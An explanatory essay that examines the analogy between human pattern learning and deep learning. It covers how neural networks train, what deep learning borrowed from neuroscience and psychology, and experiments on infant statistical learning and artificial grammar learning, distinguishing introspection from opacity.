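# The analogy between human pattern learning and deep learning, and what it explains

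## What the analogy claims

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and game-playing programs. Its programs are called neural networks, after the nerve cells of the brain. The analogy rests on the fact that people and neural networks both do pattern learning (informally, "trend-finding"). They get better at prediction or action by picking up regularities from examples, without anyone supplying the rule. A child who has seen enough dogs will recognise the next one, and so will a network, though it needs many more examples.

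In its popular form, the analogy is roughly that the brain is a pattern-finding machine and that engineers modeled deep learning on it. This is supposed to explain why neither people nor networks can tell you how they reach their answers.

Those sentences make three separate claims: a descriptive one, that brains and networks both learn regularities from examples; a historical one, that the brain inspired deep learning; and an explanatory one, that learning of this kind puts both systems beyond introspection. The claims support each other rather weakly, although together they sound like one argument. Knowing what a network is helps to show why.

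### How a network learns to spot a cat

Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what recent AI implies about human learning, gives the example of a program that sorts photographs into "cat" and "non-cat". A network that does this consists of simple units arranged in layers, and "deep" means that it has many layers. The photograph enters as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Every unit in the next layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a connection weight (a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another), combines the results and passes on a single number. The output of the final unit is the verdict, say near 1 for a cat and near 0 for anything else.

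At first the weights are random and the network's outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights using photographs that people have already labelled and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those photographs. The loss is high if the network gives 0.2 to a photograph of a cat, and low if it gives 0.9. For every weight, the training program works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss, then moves the weight a little in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and the procedure that traces the error back through the layers is called backpropagation. Each step makes very little difference, so training repeats it many times. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in its chapter *What is deep learning*, gives tens of passes over thousands of examples as typical. By the end, the network should do well on photographs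 it was not trained on.

Chatbots learn in much the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the text contains the right answer. The largest of these models have hundreds of billions of weights.

No one tells the network what a cat looks like. Whatever it has learned about ears and whiskers is spread across its weights rather than written in any line of the program.

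### Why the three claims come apart

Neural networks can have been inspired by the brain without closely resembling it. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Artificial Neural Networks with Keras* compares them to aeroplanes, which were inspired by birds but do not flap their wings. *Deep Learning with Python* accepts that some of the field's central ideas came partly from the study of the brain, particularly the visual cortex, but denies that deep learning models are models of the brain, because there is no evidence that the brain uses anything like their learning mechanisms. This denial concerns only mechanism, so it is consistent with the much weaker claim that both systems learn from examples.

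The description also fits some systems that were not inspired by the brain. Rothschild notes that gradient descent is not unique to deep learning, and that older statistical methods such as linear regression also work by lowering a loss over training data. A program that fits a straight line to the sizes and prices of a few hundred flats has learned a regularity from examples. It has learned two numbers, a starting price and a price per square metre, and anyone can read them. Since this program learns from examples without being opaque, the description cannot explain opacity by itself.

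The explanation also doesn't depend on the history. If learning from examples does make a system unreadable, it would do so even in a network whose designers knew nothing about neurons. The explanation does fail if either system doesn't learn patterns from examples, because that is the proposed cause of the unreadability. But both systems could learn that way even if the explanation were wrong.

Even experts present the claims together. *Deep learning comes full circle*, a Stanford News article, describes how the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins and his colleagues give a network the task of identifying objects in pictures, and only afterwards compare its solution with the brain's. The article calls the two methods "essentially the same". Daniel Bear, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, adds that the match is not entirely a coincidence, since one system directly inspired the other. He is right,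 and this weakens the evidence that nature and engineering reached the same answer independently. If the designers borrowed from the visual system, some of the resemblance is their own doing.

### Who makes the claim

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out an ambitious version of the analogy. It argues that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. Cannell is arguing against the "evolved modularity" view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which holds that the mind is made up of many inherited special-purpose programs for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators.

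His best evidence comes from rewired brains. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The tissue developed features typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though less well than usual. Some blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues process the echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. Deep learning provides indirect support. If a simple, general learning procedure and enough data can produce vision, speech recognition and skill at Atari games, then a brain might use an equally simple procedure.

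The ferret rewiring results are evidence against a cortex whose regions come wired for one job, but they reveal much less about how the cortex learns. Cannell reports that a wide variety of learning algorithms will reproduce the features of cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. He takes this as support for the idea of a single learning algorithm. It also means that cortex-like features in a network are weak evidence that brain and network share an algorithm, since many other algorithms would have produced them too. The first critic to reply under the essay objected that there was still no clear evidence of anything like backpropagation in the brain, and that the same regions specialise in the same tasks across people and even across species. Cannell answered that the rewiring results were decisive against modularity as he had defined it, at least for the cortex. He had already conceded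 in the essay that there was little consensus on the brain's counterpart to backpropagation.

Introspection plays no part in the essay's argument. Even if all the essay's claims are true, they give no reason to think that learning hides a mind from itself or from others. Cannell even proposes recording an AI's thoughts in searchable logs as a safety measure, which would make little sense if learned systems were unreadable by nature.

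The claim about introspection comes from a blog post, Enfascination's *The intriguing weaknesses of deep learning and deep neural networks* (2014). Its author, who has a doctorate in cognitive science, was more impressed by what networks could not do than by what they could. The post promises three design limits that networks share with the human mind but lists four. One is "the intractability of introspection". Another is bad engineering, meaning that neither system divides into neat parts that one could analyse with pencil and paper. A third is the difficulty of unlearning. For example, once you have found the cow in a certain blotchy photograph, you cannot stop seeing it, though the author admits to guessing that networks have the same difficulty. The last is fast performance after very slow training.

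The author says that none of these limits is unavoidable, because other AI systems already have introspection and tidy design. So when deep learning reproduces the mind's particular failings, the author thinks it gains "tremendous credibility as an approach to human-like AI". Scholars who compare old manuscripts reason in a similar way. They infer that two copies probably go back to a common source if both contain the same peculiar mistake, but not if they merely agree on a correct spelling. This is a respectable form of argument, but it works only if the mistake is the same in both copies.

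### Two meanings of "cannot be introspected"

For introspection, it is not obvious that the mistake is the same in humans and machines. Enfascination observes that we can know things without knowing why we know them, and that finding out how a trained network does what it does is a new machine learning problem. The first observation is about a person's account of himself, while the second is about an engineer examining a machine from outside.

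Introspection and opacity are separate ideas. A system introspects when it reports its own states or processes by some means other than watching its own behaviour. It is opaque to an outside investigator who lacks a short, understandable account of how it gets from input to output.

Literate adults can tell a handwritten 6 from an 8, or a 1 from a 7, at a glance, but they cannot work out by introspection how they do it. Deep Learning with Python challenges readers to write explicit rules for telling these digits apart in anybody's handwriting. Obvious rules, such as counting closed loops, work fairly well until an untidy 6 breaks them and requires another rule.

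The cat network also fails at introspection, but for a simpler reason: its only output is the verdict, which can't include a reason. IEEE Spectrum's *The beautiful mind of neural networks* compares understanding such a network to understanding a dog's inner world, and notes that we can't ask the network to explain its decisions because it doesn't talk. Language models now do talk and will give reasons on request, but those reasons may not match what went on inside the model.

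A network's opacity is a separate problem, and it remains even though an engineer can print out every weight and every multiplication. Lee, in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, says that offering this as an explanation of the network's decision would be like explaining the war in Ukraine by the interactions of electrons and protons. The explanation would be complete but useless. Some researchers have therefore begun to study networks by experiment, much as biologists study organisms, the magazine Nautilus reports.

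The brain is opaque too. Bear writes in *How machine learning is helping neuroscientists understand the brain* that neuroscientists know a lot about the brain's cells, and enough about how they interact to explain some reflexes and sensory phenomena such as optical illusions, but their theories cannot explain anything even slightly more complex. Neuroscientists also cannot print out the roughly hundred trillion connections of a living human brain, whereas engineers can print out those of an artificial network.

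A system can have either problem, opacity or failed introspection, without the other. A pocket calculator cannot report on itself, yet an electrical engineer can follow everything it does. A woman who truthfully says she picked the smaller flat because it was near her mother's has introspected successfully, though a neuroscientist with a scanner may have no idea how her brain arrived at the choice. Journalism about deep learning often ignores the difference. In Scientific American, the roboticist Hod Lipson describes both problems at once when he likens a network to an intelligent alien whose eyes register a fourth primary colour: we would struggle to understand how it sees the world, and it would struggle to explain this to us.

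The shared flaw in the blog post pairs a human failure of introspection with a machine's opacity. One way to repair the comparison is to say that the networks of 2014 could not introspect either. But they could not report on their own workings for the same reason a calculator can't, because nobody had given them a means of doing so, and this is hardly a deep design limit shared with people. The other way is to say that brains and networks are both opaque, which is true and worth explaining but isn't what people mean when they say they know something without knowing how.

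### What an explanatory analogy needs

Even if the claim is repaired in the second way, so that it starts from a real likeness, it still needs a step from that likeness to a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has it as well. One of its examples is from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so it is "not unreasonable" to think that they too have inhabitants. These resemblances are real, but Reid gives no reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis helps produce living creatures.

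In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse called the resemblances between the two things in an analogy horizontal relations. She called the relations within each thing, above all cause and effect, vertical relations. Reid's analogy has several horizontal relations and almost no vertical ones. According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, the philosopher Paul Bartha later thought that even Hesse's theory relied too heavily on horizontal relations.

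The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more successful analogy, from pharmacology. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping to find a drug against spasms. One of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. The resemblance was relevant because a molecule's structure strongly affects what it does in the body.

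Reid and Schaumann were trying to predict a feature they had not yet observed, whereas the popular claim about brains and networks tries to explain one already observed in both, their opacity. To support that claim, one would have to show that pattern learning makes the brain opaque, that it makes the network opaque, and that it does so in the same way. Two things can be opaque for different reasons, as when one diary is locked and another is in a language the reader doesn't know. One would also have to rule out an obvious alternative explanation, size. A brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, and a system with that many interacting parts might be impossible to explain briefly, however the parts came by their settings.

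In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch argues that a predictive inference from one case to another holds if the differences between them are causally irrelevant to the feature in question. The same test suits explanations. Rothschild names several differences between contemporary AI and human minds: AI trains on vastly more data than any person encounters, uses learning algorithms with no known biological implementation, and fails in ways that people do not. The amount of data may well be irrelevant to whether an outsider can interpret the finished system. But for introspection, it almost certainly matters that a person can talk about her own reasons and the cat network has no output for reasons.

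## What deep learning took from the study of the brain

The historical claim is the easiest of the three to check, because many of the people who built the parts of a modern network wrote down where they got their ideas. Sejnowski (2020), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, gives the usual account, that deep learning was inspired by the architecture of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Sejnowski is a neuroscientist who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s, so he knows part of this history first-hand. His account fits some parts of a network well but fits the training procedure badly.

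### The unit and the connection

The artificial unit descends from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. Because a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, they represented its activity as a statement that is either true or false. Their model neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fire together and none of its inhibitory inputs fire. A few of these neurons can be wired to compute "and", "or" and "not".

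In one example, McCulloch and Pitts designed a small circuit that reproduces a sensory illusion. If a cold object touches your skin for a moment, you feel heat, but if it stays there, you feel only cold. The circuit's "heat" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active three time steps ago and inactive two steps ago. Its "cold" neuron fires if the receptor was active on two successive steps.

The unit used in deep learning came from neuroscience, though in a drastically simplified form. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the wiring of a net never changes, which rules out learning. They argued that an imaginary fixed net could replace any net that changes with experience, but added that neither of them considered this a factual explanation. Today's units still add up their inputs, though they usually pass on a graded number instead of an all-or-nothing pulse. They lack most of the features Sejnowski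 lists in real neurons, such as specialised cell types, internal processes that run on many timescales, and connections that strengthen or fade within seconds.

In his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. This was a guess about cells, made largely to explain facts about behaviour. Deep learning kept the idea that learning happens in the strengths of connections, but mostly dropped Hebb's rule for changing them. The rule takes no account of errors, so two cells that fire together strengthen their connection whether or not the result was useful.

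### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt combined these ideas in a system that learned. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he wrote that he thought the logicians' nets were exact but unlike any brain, since they needed precisely planned wiring. He found the work of Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek the most suggestive, but complained that theories of this kind were stated too loosely to tell whether they would work. He wanted his own theory to be exact and also closer to a real brain, so he assumed that the brain's important networks are largely random at birth and used probability theory to predict what such a network could learn.

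A simple perceptron has a "retina" of light-sensitive points, which are randomly connected to a layer of association units. An association unit fires if its total input reaches a threshold, sending a signal to one or more response units. Only the connections to the response units change as the perceptron learns. Rosenblatt calculated how quickly a perceptron should learn to tell squares from circles, and he tested similar systems in simulation on an IBM 704 computer.

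Rosenblatt's group then built a perceptron, the Mark I, with 512 association units. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, reports that it learned to identify eight letters in varying positions, or the whole alphabet if every letter stayed in a fixed place. When it had to learn the alphabet in two typefaces at once, it reached only about 85% accuracy. On tasks this hard, the machine was likely to stop responding correctly to a letter if it was moved from the position where the machine had learned it.

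The same book contains the theorem for which the perceptron is famous. It concerns a rule that changes the connections only after a wrong answer, by shifting the active ones towards the right answer. If some setting of the connections would sort every training pattern correctly, and every pattern keeps coming up, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting point. Rosenblatt admitted that his first published proof was not rigorous. Novikoff gave a short proof in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*.

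The theorem applies only if such a setting exists, and Rosenblatt showed that for a perceptron of fixed size, the chance that one exists for a randomly chosen way of sorting the patterns falls towards zero as the number of patterns grows. The theorem also does not cover patterns outside the training set, although Sejnowski describes it as a guarantee about new inputs. Rosenblatt listed the inability to generalise to new stimuli among the main deficiencies of these simple perceptrons.

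Rosenblatt also explained why he wanted a rule that responds to errors. Suppose a perceptron has to tell E from X, and the trainer strengthens the connections for the correct letter every time, even when the machine is already right. Some association units respond to both letters. Because E is much more common in English text, the connections from those units increasingly favour E, until the machine calls an X an E as well. This training can even destroy a correct solution the machine already had. A rule that changes connections only after mistakes stops changing them once the machine makes none. Rosenblatt therefore had a mathematical reason for moving away from Hebb, which didn't depend on new facts about synapses.

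Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", and blamed some of its bad reputation on newspapers that had announced a thinking robot.

### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

The best evidence that deep learning drew on the study of the brain comes from vision. Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals bars and edges of light. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to the same angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple ones. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) begins its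 timeline with this discovery.

In 1980, the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned the suggestion into a network, the neocognitron. Its layers alternate between S-cells and C-cells, which he modelled on simple and complex cells, crediting Hubel and Wiesel. An S-cell detects a small feature, such as a corner, at one spot. A C-cell responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells has found that feature, so it usually keeps responding when the corner moves slightly. After several of these layers, the network can recognise a digit that has shifted or changed shape a little, which the Mark I had failed to do.

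Convolutional networks, which later dominated image recognition, have much the same layout as Fukushima's network. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American mail. Fukushima's network had organised itself without correction, but LeCun's group used backpropagation, which adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so it has far fewer weights to learn. The cortex has no known way of copying connection strengths from one place to another.

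These networks therefore combine a layout taken from the visual cortex with a training method that came from elsewhere. The chatbots that most people now have in mind when they talk about AI use a different design, the transformer, which has no equivalent of simple or complex cells.

### Where backpropagation came from

A perceptron with one layer of learning connections can sort patterns only if a weighted sum of its association units' outputs separates them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in 1969. They also doubted that anyone would find a way to train networks with more layers. According to Sejnowski, many researchers treated the question as settled and gave up on the field.

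Rosenblatt's 1962 book already contained a "back-propagating" procedure for networks with two layers of learning connections. When the output was wrong, the procedure used chance to decide which association units to correct. He used chance because a fixed rule working only from local information can get stuck. Two units that start out identical and always receive identical corrections will never learn to do different jobs. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams avoided this problem by starting with small random weights. They also used units with smooth outputs instead of all-or-nothing ones, so they could use calculus to work out the corrections.

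The calculus was much older than neural networks. It relies on the chain rule, which shows how a small change at the start of a series of calculations affects the result. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the rule to Leibniz in 1676 and gradient descent to Jacques Hadamard in 1908. By the early 1960s Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and others in control theory were applying both to systems with many stages. Control theory deals with problems such as steering an aircraft along the best path. A survey, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), finds the essence of the method in another result from that field, Pontryagin's maximum principle.

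The efficient modern form of backpropagation apparently first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, who wanted to estimate the rounding error of a computation. The thesis did not mention neural networks, and *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes backpropagation as a later rebranding of the technique. Paul Werbos discussed using it in neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis and published an application to them in 1981.

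Rumelhart and colleagues cite none of the work in control theory. They derive backpropagation from scratch using the chain rule, and credit David Parker and LeCun with discovering variants independently. They also do not claim that neurons gave them the idea. They write that the procedure "in its current form, is not a plausible model of learning in brains", but they think its success makes it worth looking for versions that are plausible.

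A more brain-like alternative to backpropagation was available at the time. Sejnowski and Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, had devised a learning procedure for networks called Boltzmann machines. Each change to a connection depends only on correlations between the inputs and outputs of single units. Sejnowski calls this a form of Hebb's rule, but says backpropagation was much more efficient.

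### Scale and attention

After 1986, the main change in the use of gradient descent was the size of the networks it trained. Networks in the 1980s rarely had more than one layer between input and output, and Sejnowski recalls that no one knew how well the learning procedures would work on bigger ones. Researchers later found that the computation needed for training grew only in proportion to the number of weights, and that performance kept improving as they added layers. Chips that do many calculations at once made this training practical. The brain also does many calculations in parallel, and Sejnowski counts this as part of the inspiration, but researchers discovered that performance keeps improving with size by building bigger networks.

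Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, takes its name from psychology, but Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 to solve an engineering problem in machine translation. Earlier translation networks had to encode a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. Attention let the network use all the original words as it produced each translated word, giving more weight to the relevant ones.

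Researchers at Google built the transformer around attention in 2017. For each word, the network scores how relevant the other available words are, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in those proportions. The researchers gave practical reasons for the design. It trained faster than networks that read one word after another, and it made links between distant words easier to learn. Human attention is limited, so someone who follows one conversation at a party misses most of the others, whereas a transformer scores all the available words.

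### What came from psychology

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers, draws heavily on experiments on animals. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by actions such as pulling a loop. The cats escaped faster with practice, and he concluded that animals tend to repeat actions that have satisfying results. Rosenblatt was already writing about reward and punishment for perceptrons in 1958.

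In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal in a conditioning experiment learns in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what it got. Their rule has the same form as one that two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, had published in 1960 for training adaptive circuits. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who founded much of modern reinforcement learning, began with models of conditioning like Rescorla and Wagner's and also drew on control theory. They extended the idea so that a program could learn from the difference between one prediction and the next, without waiting for the final reward. Some dopamine cells in the brain appear to signal a similar prediction error.

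Sutton still judges learning methods by whether animals learn that way. Rothschild quotes him saying that learning from labelled examples "is not something that happens in nature", since squirrels don't go to school.

Psychologists also worked on backpropagation. One of them, David Rumelhart, belonged to the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, whose members offered networks as models of the mind. In a 1986 passage that Rothschild quotes, they hoped for "psychologically accurate mechanistic accounts of the phenomena of human cognition". They were less concerned with anatomy. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) point out in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that classic models of this kind dealt with higher-level cognitive tasks and did not try to match their units to parts of the brain.

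An example in the 1986 backpropagation paper shows why the method would interest a psychologist. Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a small network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunts are. The trees had the same shape, but nothing in the input indicated this. After learning 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right. Some of its internal units had come to represent useful categories that no one had given it. One distinguished English people from Italians, another tracked generations, and a third tracked branches of the family.

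Machine learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation when support vector machines, a rival statistical method, overtook it at reading handwritten digits. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reports that psychologists kept working with backpropagation, and attributes its success to its use in psychology.

### How much the history proves

The study of the brain inspired the artificial unit, the idea of learning by changing connections, and the layout of convolutional networks. It did not inspire backpropagation or the transformer's attention, and reinforcement learning is more accurately described as inspired by animal behaviour. In a present-day chatbot, the main idea taken from neuroscience is the use of simple units with adjustable connections.

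Deep learning still drew more on the study of the brain than older kinds of AI did. Sejnowski once asked Allen Newell, who helped found AI in the 1950s, why the field's pioneers had ignored the brain. Newell replied that too little had been known about it to be of much help. Rothschild says the brain inspired neural networks more directly than it inspired the hand-written rules of classical AI, which is sound as a comparison between two traditions of engineering.

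Deep learning's early resemblance to the brain is weak evidence that today's networks work like one, because engineers spent decades keeping what performed well and changing the rest. They preferred backpropagation to the Boltzmann procedure, which was more brain-like but less efficient, and most of them have since given up all-or-nothing units. Even identical behaviour would not show that a network and a brain work the same way. McCulloch and Pitts noted in 1943 that for any logical expression their nets could compute, indefinitely many differently wired nets compute it.

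O'Reilly compares neural networks to aeroplanes, whose designers took more from birds than the idea of flying. Sejnowski points out that the Wright brothers watched gliding birds closely, and that the upturned wingtips of modern jets, which save about 5% of fuel, look much like an eagle's. Engineers can be confident that the two kinds of wingtip do the same job because they understand how both reduce drag, whether or not aircraft designers ever studied birds.

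For the same reason, a method's origin outside biology does not prove that the brain works differently. Backpropagation has roots in control theory and was not copied from neurons, but evolution could have produced something similar. Only evidence about how brains learn can show whether it did.

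## How people learn regularities without being told the rule

Psychologists usually test pattern learning by giving people examples of invented material that follows a hidden rule, then checking what they have learned. Because the material is new to everyone, any knowledge of it must come from the examples.

### How infants find words

Speech has no reliable gaps between words, as people notice when they listen to an unfamiliar language. Babies have this problem with every language, and they hear three or four syllables a second.

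Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested one possible solution in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996). A syllable predicts the next one better inside a word than across the boundary between two words. The measure of this is the transitional probability, the share of a syllable's occurrences that a particular other syllable follows:

transitional probability of Y given X = (number of times Y follows X) / (number of times X occurs)

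Suppose a baby hears only "pretty baby, pretty doggy, pretty mummy". "Pre" occurs three times and "ty" follows it every time, so the transitional probability is 3/3, or 1. "Ty" also occurs three times, but "ba" follows it only once, which gives 1/3. The drop suggests that a word ends after "ty".

In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for two minutes to a flat synthetic voice that ran four nonsense words together in random order, as in "bidakupadotigolabu". The only clue to the word boundaries was the transitional probability between syllables, which was 1 within words and about 1/3 between them. Each infant then heard single words and scrambled strings of the same syllables, which kept playing for as long as the infant looked towards a blinking light. Infants listened to the scrambled strings for 8.85 seconds on average and to the words for 7.97, presumably because the scrambled strings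 were new to them.

In the second, harder experiment, another 24 infants had to distinguish words from "part-words" such as "pigola", which joins the end of "daropi" to the start of "golatu". They had heard both during the two minutes, but they listened to the part-words for longer, 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 seconds for the words.

These differences are under a second, so two experiments with 24 babies each would be weak evidence alone. But Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, counts dozens of confirmations with other materials and other species. The second result could also have reflected simple frequency, because the words had come up three times as often as the part-words. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, the same team made some words twice as common as others, so that certain part-words occurred as often as the rarer words. The infants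 still distinguished those part-words from the rarer words. In their review *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) conclude that infants do use transitional probabilities, though learners can also use simple frequency.

Nobody rewarded these infants or labelled anything for them. In this respect, they were more like a chatbot learning from raw text than like the cat network, which learned from labelled photographs. Aslin and Saffran point out that no learner could check every statistic in a stream of speech, because there are infinitely many. They think evolved biases and earlier learning narrow the search. For example, a child who already knows some words can start looking for regularities in the order of words.

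### Reber's invented grammar

The best-known experiments with adults began with the psychologist Arthur Reber, who introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967 for learning that shows in people's performance even though they cannot fully state what they learned. Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters and told them only afterwards that the strings followed a set of rules. He then showed them new strings and asked which ones followed the same rules.

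The rules, called an artificial grammar, work like a railway map on which every stretch of track adds a letter. In part of one grammar that Reber used later, a string starts with M, followed by any number of Ts or none, then a V, and either ends there or adds one more T. This produces MTTV, MVT and MTVT. Another route starts with VX and produces strings such as VXM. No route produces MTVV, because one V can never follow another.

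Reber's participants sorted about 79% of the new strings correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. A teaching page from Emory University reports that most people who try the task get 70–80%. Other versions are harder. The average was 63% in two studies whose data Dienes used to test computer models of the task. The participants could not describe the grammar. Reber, Batterink and colleagues recall in *Implicit Learning*, a history of the field, that this was a surprise, because people seemed to have become sensitive to the structure without being aware of it.

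Scores near 60% may not reflect learning. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Pierre Perruchet collected results from untrained groups and found accuracies from 45% to 60%, possibly because some strings look more regular than others. To show learning, a trained group therefore has to score higher than an untrained one, but many early experiments compared it only with the chance level of 50%.

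### Rules or letter pairs

Arthur Reber believed that his participants had unconsciously abstracted the grammar. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) proposed that the participants had mostly learned which letters can appear next to each other.

In their first experiment, some students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Others studied only the separate letter pairs that made up those strings, in roughly the same proportions, so they could not have learned how a whole string is built. On the sorting test, the students who had studied pairs scored 57%, while the two groups that had studied whole strings scored 63% and 60%. Some of the test strings began with a letter that the grammar does not allow in first position, which only students who had seen whole strings could know. When those strings were excluded, the students who had studied pairs scored 61% and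 the others scored 59%.

The second experiment compared two kinds of illegal string. Some, like MTVV, contained a forbidden pair, in this case VV. Others, like MVXM, contained only legal pairs but had one in the wrong place, since VX may only come at the start of a string. Perruchet and Pacteau scored each student as the percentage of illegal strings rejected minus the percentage of legal strings rejected, so that guessing gives a score of zero. Students scored 19.6 on forbidden pairs and 7.0 on misplaced ones. Those who had trained on random strings scored close to zero on both. The students had therefore learned something about where pairs belong, mainly at the beginning of a string, but much less than they had learned about which pairs are allowed.

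Reber also had evidence for his view. In 1977, he and Lewis had people study the strings and then solve anagrams. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions correlated with the frequencies across everything the grammar could produce (0.72), but not with those in the strings they had studied (0.04). This suggested that they had learned the grammar itself. However, *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* reports that people who had studied only letter pairs produced the same pattern of correlations, because the anagrams themselves made certain pairs more likely.

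Another argument for abstraction comes from transfer experiments, which test people on the same grammar with different letters. People still do somewhat better than chance, although the letter pairs from training no longer help. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reply that even a reliable transfer effect doesn't prove people acquired the grammar during training. Someone who remembers a few fragments of MTTV could notice during the test that HBBK has a double letter in the same place.

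Machines can do the sorting task without being given any sorting rules. Dienes compared neural networks with human results, and only the networks using the error-correcting learning rule that Widrow and Hoff had published for adaptive circuits passed all his tests. Learning by fragments can also work for material very different from letter strings. In *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, Bennett and Gobet (2025) present a model that builds up "chunks", familiar groups of elements, from raw text, chess positions and musical scores. They used it to simulate how individual listeners classify pieces of music. Such models show that chunks could be enough for these tasks, though people may do them another way.

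Remembered fragments can't explain all of this learning. In 1999, Gary Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable sentences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and they listened longer to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which kept it. They could not have used remembered pairs, because none of the syllables were the same. Aslin and Saffran add that learners generalise more broadly after hearing many different examples of a pattern than after only a few.

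To assess the claim about introspection, we first need to know what people learned. If Reber's participants mostly learned letter pairs, they couldn't state the grammar because they didn't know it, and their failure to state it doesn't show a failure of introspection. Someone who has learned only the turns on her way to work can't draw a map of the city for the same reason.

### Whether the knowledge is unconscious

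In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John set two conditions for any test of awareness. The test must cover the information people used to perform the task, and it must be sensitive enough to detect all their relevant conscious knowledge. Asking people to describe the grammar fails the first condition if they relied on letter pairs. An open question such as "What did you notice?" may fail the second, since people often leave out hunches and half-remembered details.

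In a better test, Perruchet and Pacteau's third experiment had students study whole strings and then rate all 25 possible letter pairs from 1 (certainly not in the strings) to 6 (certainly in them). Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4, and the rest averaged 3.3. The researchers then calculated how students would have sorted the strings from the first experiment if they had rejected every string containing a pair they didn't recognise. This strategy would have scored 18.9, close to the 17.2 that real students had scored. The researchers had to choose which ratings counted as "not recognised", and they adjusted the cutoff because their first choices produced too few or too many rejections. The adjustment helps to explain why the number of rejections matched, but not why the accuracy did.

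In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and Shanks applied similar standards to decision-making and found little good evidence that unconscious knowledge guided people's choices. One of their cases was a gambling game with four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run. Early studies reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they knew why. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, players who chose well could usually say which decks were better.

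Defenders of implicit learning reply that recognising a letter pair may itself be partly unconscious, since a pair can feel familiar to people who don't remember where they saw it. Dienes has also reported that people sort strings better than chance even when they believe they are guessing.

*Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* reports that 13 amnesic patients sorted new strings as accurately as 14 people with normal memory, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Knowlton and Squire (1996) found that such patients could also do the task when the letters changed. These results suggest that the brain has a way of learning regularities that doesn't depend on conscious memory of the examples. Kinder and Shanks disagreed, showing in simulations that a single weakened memory system could produce the same results, because sorting needs less detail than recognising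 a particular string.

The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013) objects to defining implicit learning by lack of awareness, because that requires a precise account of consciousness, which nobody has. A healthy person's memory systems also work in parallel, so she may form conscious memories of the strings while another system does the learning that guides her answers. If so, her awareness of some letter pairs wouldn't prove that she used it to sort the strings.

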